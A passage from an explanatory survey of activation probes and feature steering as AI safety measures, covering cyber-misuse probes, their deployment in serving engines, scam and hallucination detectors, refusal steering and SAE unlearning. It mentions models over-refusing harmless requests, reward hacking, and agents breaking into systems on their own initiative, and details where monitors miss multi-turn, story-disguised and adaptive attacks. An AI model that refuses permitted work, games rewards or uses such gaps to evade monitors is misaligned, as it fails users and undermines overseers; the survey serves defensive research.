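| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
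| Long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The dual-use problem shows in the false alarms. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a known software flaw. The text monitor, a larger model that reads the text, did worse on such questions.

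The weighted error reflects a choice about who should bear these mistakes. When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a security question. This is sensible for a service used by millions of programmers, but the false alarms it tolerates fall on people who defend systems for a living.

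Better pooling fixed the length problem but helped much less with disguised attacks. The selected probe missed a quarter of the conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, and more than 40% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The text monitor missed about half as many of each. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

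They also compared the new designs with an attention probe trained directly on long inputs, which had a weighted error of 2.4%. The new designs therefore mainly reduce the compute needed for training rather than improve detection. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, tested about 2,500 further designs. Its final design had an error of 2.5%, about the same as the selected probe, and also relied on maxima over tokens.

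In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper states in one place that a variant of the selected probe beats every language model tested. The uncertainty is large, so "comparable", the paper's word elsewhere, is a fairer description.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

A comparable probe is still very useful because it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads every prompt. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe and a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. In Anthropic's cascade for weapons, by contrast, a high probe score only sends the exchange to the text monitor, and the decision is then based on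 both the probe and the monitor.

When Flash decided about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash. Sending Flash more prompts than the best setting did made the results worse, presumably because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash misjudged. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results at every cost.

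### A probe with a memory

The Gemini probe classifies each input as a whole. This is less useful for an agent that works for an hour, because the operator needs to know which step to stop. Alfano and colleagues, at the AI developer Reflection AI, designed their Iris Cyber Probe in November 2026 to identify that step. It scores every token of a session with the company's model Beam, including the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its commands.

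Windows and maxima have no memory beyond what the activations themselves contain. The Iris probe has a small memory of its own, in the form of a recurrent network that updates a list of 128 numbers at each token. The probe takes the activation entering one middle layer, 5,120 numbers long, and reduces it to a list *x* of 64 numbers. A network called a minGRU then updates the memory *m*. In its basic form, the update is

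gₜ = sigmoid(A xₜ + a)

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ (B xₜ + b)

where *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* hold learned numbers and the calculation treats each entry of the memory separately. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old value the new one replaces. A logistic regression on *m* gives the harm score. The whole probe has 349,697 learned numbers, against 501 billion in Beam.

A moving average is a similar update with the gate fixed at 0.5, so after ten tokens it retains only a thousandth of an earlier value. A recurrent probe can learn to open the gate for informative tokens and almost close it for the rest. If the gate stays at 0.001, a value keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens. In principle, the probe could retain a sign that a server belongs to someone else until the user asks the agent to log in, but the published tests don't show what it actually stores.

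Memory mainly helped the Iris probe locate harm within a session. At the main threshold, it detected 93.1% of the harmful parts of sessions, compared with 83.3% for a probe with no memory. The two probes differed less in detecting sessions that contained any harm (94.1% against 92.7%). Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did about as well as the minGRU, so the advantage seems to come from memory in general.

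### Labels for each part of a session

Most earlier probes were trained on one label per turn or conversation. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, such a label can't mark the request as harmful and the reply as harmless. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, taking the earlier conversation into account. If its answers left the verdict uncertain, the chunk got no label and served only as context.

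The training set contained about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. Training used a version of the softmax-weighted loss that Anthropic introduced for its weapons probe. This loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk.

The researchers trained matched pairs of probes on the same sessions, one with a label for each chunk and one with a label for each session. They scored the probes by AUC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. In one pair, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90, and for locating harmful assistance from 0.61 to 0.86. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. Labelling each chunk is therefore worthwhile if the operator wants to interrupt a particular step, but not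 for deciding which sessions to review afterwards.

### Comparison with text monitors

The main test used 6,282 sessions that were not in the probe's training data. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three language models that read each completed chunk and its context. The best of the three was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two settings below are thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

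| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

These figures come from the probe's developer, and the headline comparison of 93.1% with 72.7% needs some qualification. The Iris probe flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 at the same setting. After allowing for this, it still scored higher, with 0.88 against 0.78 on the measure that covers false positive rates up to 10%. At the 5% setting, the two were almost equally good at recognising that a session contained harm, but Kimi K3 more often failed to identify the particular step. In the billing example, Kimi K3 gave the request to destroy the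 ledger a score of 55 out of 100, below its threshold of 63, while the Iris probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out.

The test also favours the probe because the same judge labelled the training and test data. The probe had a million examples of how this judge applies the policy, while the text monitors had only a written version of the policy and one attempt at each chunk. All three text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates on a test with different labels, which consisted of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. However, these were isolated requests, and the probe's training had focused on long sessions.

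Even when the probe detects harm, the alert may come late. In the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before that chunk in 279 and after it in 795 (28%). The probe never flagged the other 168. Some alerts on chunks labelled harmless may have been correct, because when the researchers read flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many with that label appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed.

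### Why the 5% setting is not a rate for ordinary traffic

For the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues adjusted the threshold until at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions contained any flagged chunk. These sessions were deliberately difficult, and many came from simulated cyber tasks and from companies that supply security data. Some came from real use of deployed models, but they can't be a random sample of that use, because about 45% of the deployment sessions in the matching test set contained harm.

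The probe flags ordinary programming much less often. With the threshold unchanged, it flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions (0.56%) from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. At the 1% setting, it flagged 0.09%. Text monitors that read whole sessions flagged even fewer, between none and 0.09% at the 5% setting, but the procedures differed, so the comparison is inexact.

The false-positive rate in a real service would depend on its users. If 2% of harmless sessions resembled the difficult test sessions, which the probe flagged 5.4% of the time, and the rest resembled SWE-chat, the overall rate would be about 0.66%. If half of a security company's harmless sessions were difficult ones, its rate would be about 3%. The rate could be even higher for some kinds of security work. The probe flagged 19% of harmless test sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems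 by attacking them, though the standard error was almost 9 percentage points. As with weapons, most alerts could still be false if real attacks are rare.

### Running a probe inside a live service

Reflection AI reports that the probe lowers output by 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues measured this with 64 simultaneous users, with Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) and the probe on a fifth. Counting the fifth GPU, output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the original four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Part of this delay is deliberate, since users receive a token only after the probe has scored it.

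The probe needs comparatively little arithmetic, about 690,000 operations per token. Getting the activations to it in time is harder. To use processors efficiently, a serving engine (the software that runs a model for many users) mixes tokens from different requests into one large table, whose layout changes at every step. Running a probe therefore requires tracking which user each row belongs to and where in the conversation it comes from.

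Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes open-source software that works out again at every step which rows belong to which request, and sends the right activations to a separate copy of the probe for each request. An operator can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe delays the next token until it has finished, and can stop the request. An asynchronous probe runs in the background and adds no delay, but if it falls behind, the operator must choose between skipping activations and slowing the model down.

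The operator must also decide what happens when an inline probe doesn't return a result in time. The software can let the model continue, which risks letting an attack through, or stop the request, which means refusing it because of a technical fault. With vLLM, a widely used serving engine, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the batch, and a request usually produces at least one more token after the probe stops it.

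An error in this software can make a good probe useless. In some models served by vLLM, the obvious place to read the residual stream contains only the latest layer's contribution to it. A probe trained on the full stream would receive the wrong numbers but still return plausible scores. Khatri therefore checks that activations from vLLM match those from a simpler reference program.

The speed measurements for *Undercurrent* come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop. Eight inline probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model needed. Khatri, whose company Wrynx publishes the software, makes no claim about the slowdown on GPUs, where the model is much faster and the same delay would be a larger share of the running time. *Undercurrent*'s support for vLLM is still experimental.

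Reflection AI also provides instructions for adding its probe to vLLM and to SGLang, a similar engine. Goodfire, the company behind Rakuten's personal-data filter, had worked on the same problem for larger models, and in February 2026 it described collecting three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking through a serving engine. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the probes Goodfire later built for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task.

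In October 2026, Goodfire published *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*. Alfano and colleagues cite it as recent work that builds probes into a serving engine, and note that Goodfire has not openly released the integration. They did not test their own probe against Goodfire's monitors, so their results don't show which works better. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, is the source of the description of the monitors as "production".

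### Evidence from live products

Google makes the clearest statement that cyber probes protect customers' conversations. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and say elsewhere that these probes target cyber attacks. Because the findings only "informed" the deployment, the live probes may not have the selected design or the error rates in the table. Kramár and colleagues also call the deployment successful without giving a count of attacks detected.

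OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour by OpenAI's own models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds about 20% to the computation it monitors, far more than a probe alone would, though the overhead varies greatly between workloads. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the internal system.

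OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it monitors all external use of the model with tools, through a system that "parallels" the internal one, so probes probably also run on customer traffic. The stated purpose is to detect misalignment, such as an agent breaking into a system on its own initiative, rather than a customer using the agent to attack someone. The same probe might detect both, but a detector for unauthorised behaviour by the model could miss an attack in which the model does exactly what the user asked. *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a probe that, according to Alfano and colleagues, uses attention pooling with one label per turn.

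Neither Google DeepMind's paper nor Reflection AI's paper describes a case in which a probe stopped an attack on a real target. The nearest evidence comes from Reflection AI's recorded deployment sessions. The Iris probe detected 92.5% of the sessions the judge had labelled harmful at its 5% setting, and 72.7% at its 1% setting. These users did not write their prompts for a test, so the result is better evidence about real misuse than results from simulated sessions. But the probe scored the sessions after they were recorded, and a harmful label doesn't establish that the user had a victim or would have succeeded.

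Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 attempts (8.27%) had succeeded. The Iris probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. If every alert had stopped the attack, the success rate would have been 0.56%.

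Gray Swan also supplied some of the probe's training data, which may have made Gray Swan's attacks easier to recognise. More importantly, Shade did not interact with the probe, so it could not learn from the probe's alerts. For 16 of the 88 behaviours, the probe still missed at least one successful attack, and a real attacker would need to find only one of these attacks and reuse it.

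## Warning the user

Someone who receives a scam could become its victim, so the useful response is to warn them. A language model can recognise the scam and write a warning in its answer, as when someone pastes a text message into a chatbot and asks whether it is genuine. Alternatively, a product can read a signal inside the model, such as a feature's strength or a probe's score, and show an alert when the signal passes a threshold. Anthropic's guess that the scam email feature helps Claude warn people is about warnings the model writes itself.

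Many people already ask for such warnings. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that ChatGPT receives about 15 million messages a month asking it to check for scams. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them.

But a model can recognise a scam and still fail to warn anyone if nobody asks. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports that some models identify phishing websites almost perfectly when asked. (Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or other data.) The same models can still carry out the scam when they work as agents with access to email and a password vault. 1Password, which built the benchmark, gave the models a 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats, and critical failures fell from 65 to 2. An internal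 signal could also help because it doesn't depend on anyone asking, but it would have to compete with a short written guide.

### How well models recognise scams from text

Any internal signal should be compared with a baseline model that only reads the message. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit and asked four models whether each was a scam. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. It also refused to evaluate almost 4% of them because of profanity and other inappropriate content, so a scammer might evade it by swearing. A Mistral model fine-tuned to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations.

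All four models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, which start as a casual misdirected message and build trust before money comes up. The harmless conversations were ordinary chat, which looks less like a scam than a real bank alert does, so the 0.5% figure is probably too low for a real inbox.

When a model screens email for phishing, its instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models decide whether to follow or block the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. Averaged over six general sets of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% of the phishing emails but also blocked 70.2% of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of phishing emails with one set of instructions and 97% with another that stressed efficiency.

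Litvak then wrote instructions about concrete signs of phishing, chiefly a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's. With the best instructions, GPT-5.2 caught 93.4% of phishing emails and blocked only 2.0% of legitimate ones. However, the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, whereas real colleagues often share links to other domains, such as Google Docs or Zoom. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains. Attackers can also register one domain and use it for both the address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of phishing emails with matching domains of this kind.

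Some messages don't contain enough information for anyone to tell whether they are scams. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) labelled 802 of 2,742 real samples "uncertain", a category for cases that experts can't settle without outside information such as the sender's address. A probe that reads a model's activations has the same limitation, because the model computes them from the same text.

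None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes.

### What scam-warning products use

Commercial products add information about the sender. According to Google's *Android Security*, Google Messages filters spam by sender reputation and content, and an AI model on the phone checks messages from unknown senders for the patterns of conversational scams. For calls, Google's *Use Scam Detection* says that Pixel 9 and later devices detect scams with Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone, and that detection is not 100% accurate. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes similar warnings, which users can override, about website notifications in Chrome.

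Newer products also use AI models. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta announces new device-based WhatsApp tool* (2026) describes Scam Alert, a WhatsApp feature in beta testing since August that looks for scam patterns in chats. Moon's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (2026) reports that Google is bringing Gemini to Android's scam warnings.

Checking links against lists of known malicious ones is a weak substitute for reading the message. Lu and Butler looked up 31,288 links from the scams they studied on VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal had never analysed 22,344 of them, and of the rest, 64% had not been flagged by any engine.

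Google and Meta attribute their warnings to AI models, but this doesn't show how the models produce them. A model might write a verdict, or a classifier might read the model's activations. These products are therefore not evidence that any warning users see comes from an internal feature or probe. Rakuten's filter does use internal features in a product, but it removes personal data and doesn't warn anyone.

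### A probe for high-stakes conversations

The closest test of an internal signal covers conversations that might lead to significant harm, a broader category than scams. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes to recognise these conversations, such as someone asking a general chatbot for medical or investment advice.

The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and a message for each. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to gather evidence of illegal waste dumping, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. They varied the language, length and tone, and discarded ambiguous cases. This left about 8,000 messages, which they used to train probes on one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

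The test data came from six other sources, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, and social media posts about mental health. The attention probe had an average AUC of 0.916, about as good as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the probe learned more than the style of its synthetic training data. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the same tests.

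The results varied between datasets, though, and the probe did worse than every text monitor on the mental health posts. Individual words could also mislead it. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

The test was also easier than real use because half the examples were high-stakes and the researchers had again removed ambiguous ones. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels stakes. Human reviewers agreed with those labels more often (87%) than with each other (78%).

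At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough where false alarms affect users directly. They recommend using the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe improved considerably after further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted text monitor. The text monitors got no such examples.

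The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute. It takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, while a text monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison excludes the compute needed to produce the activations, on the assumption that Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user.

That assumption holds for a chatbot or an assistant that reads a person's email anyway. A mail filter that doesn't otherwise run a language model would have to compute the activations first. Running Llama 3.3 70B only up to the probe's layer, 31 of 80, would still take about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the smaller text monitor takes.

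### From one email to a warning

Suppose an assistant reads the email "Hello. We are holding your parcel. Pay £1.99 today or we will return it." One of McKenzie and colleagues' designs, the softmax probe, scores each token and then takes an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight. With a constant *b* added, the calculation is

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

score = sigmoid(Σₜ vₜ zₜ), where vₜ = exp(zₜ/5) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/5)

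For simplicity, let activations have two entries, and let training have produced *w* = (3, 2) and *b* = −2. Four of the tokens are enough to show the calculation:

| Token | Activation *h* | *z* | Weight *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | (0, 0) | −2 | 0.09 |
| "parcel" | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0.13 |
| "Pay" | (2, 1) | 6 | 0.43 |
| "today" | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.35 |

The weighted average is about 4.17, which gives a score of 0.98. A genuine courier's email that asks for a customs fee by Friday might have the values −2, 0, 5 and 1.5, which give a score of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, chosen using a set of harmless emails, the assistant warns about only the first email, while a threshold of 0.9 would make it warn about both.

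The score doesn't include a reason, so the product can either show a fixed message, such as "This may be a scam. Don't use the link. Contact the courier through its official website," or pass the email to a language model that checks it and writes an explanation. With a probe built on features, the product might be able to list the concepts that raised the score, such as urgency or a request for payment, but this would help only if the features were labeled accurately.

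If the genuine courier sent the same words as the scammer, both messages would score 0.98. Only information from outside the text, such as a verified sender, could tell them apart.

### What false alarms cost

Consider someone who receives 20 harmless messages a day and one scam a week, or 7,300 harmless messages and 52 scams a year. The measured error rates would produce the following warnings:

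| Detector | Correct warnings a year | False warnings a year | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general instructions | 50 | 5,125 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2, tuned instructions | 49 | 146 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3, simple question | 48 | 37 | 57% |
| High-stakes probe | 22 | 73 | 23% |

The rates come from different tests, and the probe's test was not about scams, so readers can't use the table to rank the detectors. It does show that a 1% false positive rate is high for a personal inbox. Lu and Butler note that production spam filters typically keep both false positive and false negative rates below 1%.

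Checking only messages from unknown senders can reduce false alarms. If 15 of the 20 daily messages come from known contacts and all the scams come from strangers, the probe's false warnings fall from 73 to about 18 a year, and more than half of its warnings are correct. Similarly, Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* states that call detection never runs on calls with the user's contacts.

False alarms may also affect some users much more than others. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English, but an average of 24.1% after translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

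People who see many false warnings may learn to dismiss the true ones, an effect that security researchers call habituation. A detector's error rates don't measure this effect, so a developer has to study how people respond to the warnings. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated scam calls. One group of participants got no alerts, another got a single alert when the call turned to financial information, and a third got running predictions of what the scammer would say next. Participants who got the running predictions were the most suspicious during the scam.

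This suggests that a warning's content and timing matter as well as its accuracy. However, the researchers had told all participants that a call might be fraudulent, which made them suspicious beforehand. The experiment also didn't compare people who had seen many false warnings with people who had seen few, so it doesn't show how quickly people would start ignoring a poor detector's warnings.

### Flagging invented facts as the model writes

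A model's own mistakes, such as an invented court case in a legal answer, can also harm the user. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled every token in long answers from several models by searching the web to check each name, date and citation.

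An invented item often has only one wrong part. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Training therefore began by scoring every token and gradually shifted towards the highest-scoring token in each item, so the probe didn't have to flag the harmless words "born in".

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. Training a small set of extra weights in the model together with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71 and takes far more computation. The probes clearly outperformed the alternatives that work in real time here, though checking each claim against outside sources is still more thorough.

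The better probe detected only 72% of invented items at a false positive rate of 10%. In an answer with 40 correct items and 10 invented ones, it would highlight about seven of the invented items and four of the correct ones. Some of the probe's errors may come from the labels, since the labelling method caught only about 81% of errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged about 16% of unchanged items. The probe is also not designed to detect false statements that connect real people and events.

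Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token scored too high. The remaining answers were right more often, but meaningfully reducing invented facts also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for production.

A probe attached to one model worked almost as well on text from another, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Much of the signal must therefore be recoverable from the text alone, without access to any internal sign that the model writing it was making things up. A service could run the probe on a separate open model, though this requires an extra pass through each answer.

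Later work has tried other detectors. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines several kinds of signal, and reports that probes score lower at locating the invented tokens than at judging a whole answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect invented content but steering the model's activations did not correct it. A product could still use such a probe to tell the user which facts to check.

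## Suppressing or removing a capability inside the model

A warning leaves the model as capable of harm as before. Developers can also change the model itself, with one of three aims. They can make it less inclined to use an ability, as refusal training does. They can block the ability while the model runs, for instance by clamping a feature. Or they can delete the knowledge behind the ability, so that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) no longer encode it.

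Suppressing a capability and removing it can look the same in ordinary use, because the model stops giving harmful answers in both cases. Brief retraining helps tell them apart. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology should need about as much training to regain it as a model that was never trained on the subject. If the ability returns after a few training steps, the knowledge was still in the model. Retraining on unrelated text is an even clearer test, since that text can't teach the missing facts.

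| Aim | Example | Can a clever prompt restore the ability? | Can brief retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less inclined | Training the model to refuse | Often | Yes |
| Blocked while running | Clamping a feature | Not if the block works | Usually, and someone with the weights can simply remove the block |
| Knowledge deleted | Never training on the material | Only if the prompt supplies the knowledge | No |

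Fast recovery during retraining shows that the knowledge remained in the model, but slow recovery doesn't prove that it was deleted, because a different kind of retraining might have restored it faster.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

Five months after the scam email demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering on a larger scale. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. They tested the steered model on multiple-choice questions about social bias, abortion, immigration and general knowledge.

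For all 29 features, the model's general knowledge held up fairly well at settings between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. The earlier demonstration probably used the same scale, in which case the setting of 10 that produced the scam email was well outside the useful range.

Within the range, some features had the effects their labels suggest. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Turning up "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Anthropic points out that such labels describe only the texts on which a feature is active.

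The best results came from a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance". Steering with it at a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing the model's accuracy on the bias questions. In a small side experiment, though, written instructions changed the intended answers about as much as steering did, with similar side effects. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

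### Steering a model towards refusal

A developer can also strengthen a feature that makes the model refuse. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making petrol bombs and recorded which features were active while it refused, finding fewer than 100 that were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped candidates from this group on a sample of 250 other prompts and chose the one that raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently.

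The table compares clamping at two strengths against a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told the model to consider safety before answering. MMLU tests broad general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school-level maths.

| | Unmodified | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
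| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the milder setting, refusals of harmful requests rose by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The system prompt was less effective against single harmful requests but more effective against jailbreaks spread over several turns, and it barely reduced general ability. However, the model refused harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), 55% of the time with the system prompt and 36% with the milder clamp.

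The steered model scored lower on tests because its answers were worse. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a test question, and on MMLU it tended to choose option C. Strengthening a feature for philosophy could do even more damage, and produced the claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping in general, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

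Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with refusals of harmful requests rising from 60% to 80% and the MMLU score falling from 68% to 59%. The researchers used fairly small autoencoders, so finer features from larger ones might do less harm. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier gives an uncertain result for a prompt, which would spare most users the side effects.

### Removing hazardous biology through features

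Most work on unlearning, or deleting knowledge from a model, uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, chosen to stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested whether features could remove this knowledge from two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

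Whenever a chosen feature was active, they clamped it to a negative value. Clamping a feature from a strength of 2 to −20, for example, subtracts 22 times its direction from the activation. Setting it to zero subtracts only 2 times the direction, and zeroing features had no noticeable effect in their tests. Other features, or the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, may have carried the same information.

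One example is a feature for evolution and natural selection, tested on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. At around −20, it switched to a wrong answer, also with more than 99% probability. A model that had forgotten the fact would probably guess, so this confident error looks more like interference than forgetting.

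To test that suspicion, Farrell and colleagues kept the chosen features as triggers but pushed the activation along unrelated directions. In the older Gemma model, this removed answers just as well as pushing along the features' own directions. This suggests that the features served only to detect biology questions, and that any large push would then disrupt the model. In the newer model, the features' own directions worked much better.

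The main comparison was with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method that pushes activations on hazardous texts towards a random direction and keeps those on ordinary texts close to their original values. Clamping 10 to 20 features could remove about as many answers as RMU. It did more damage than RMU to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve a great deal.

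### Clamping only when the topic comes up

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues propose Dynamic SAE Guardrails. This method measures the share of tokens in a text on which at least one of the selected features is active, and clamps the features only if that share is unusually high. The main experiment used a threshold that 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages exceed. A passing mention of a virus in a history question therefore usually doesn't trigger clamping, whereas Farrell and colleagues' method would intervene at that word. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also clamps features conditionally.

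The table shows results for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The untreated model scores 100% on both sets of questions because the researchers kept only questions it always got right. Random guessing would score 25%. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations out of 10.

| | Hazardous biology | Unrelated MMLU questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
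| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

This is a large improvement, but the unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and ageing. They don't show how much worse the model's answers would be for a biology student, whose harmless questions are the most likely to set off the clamp.

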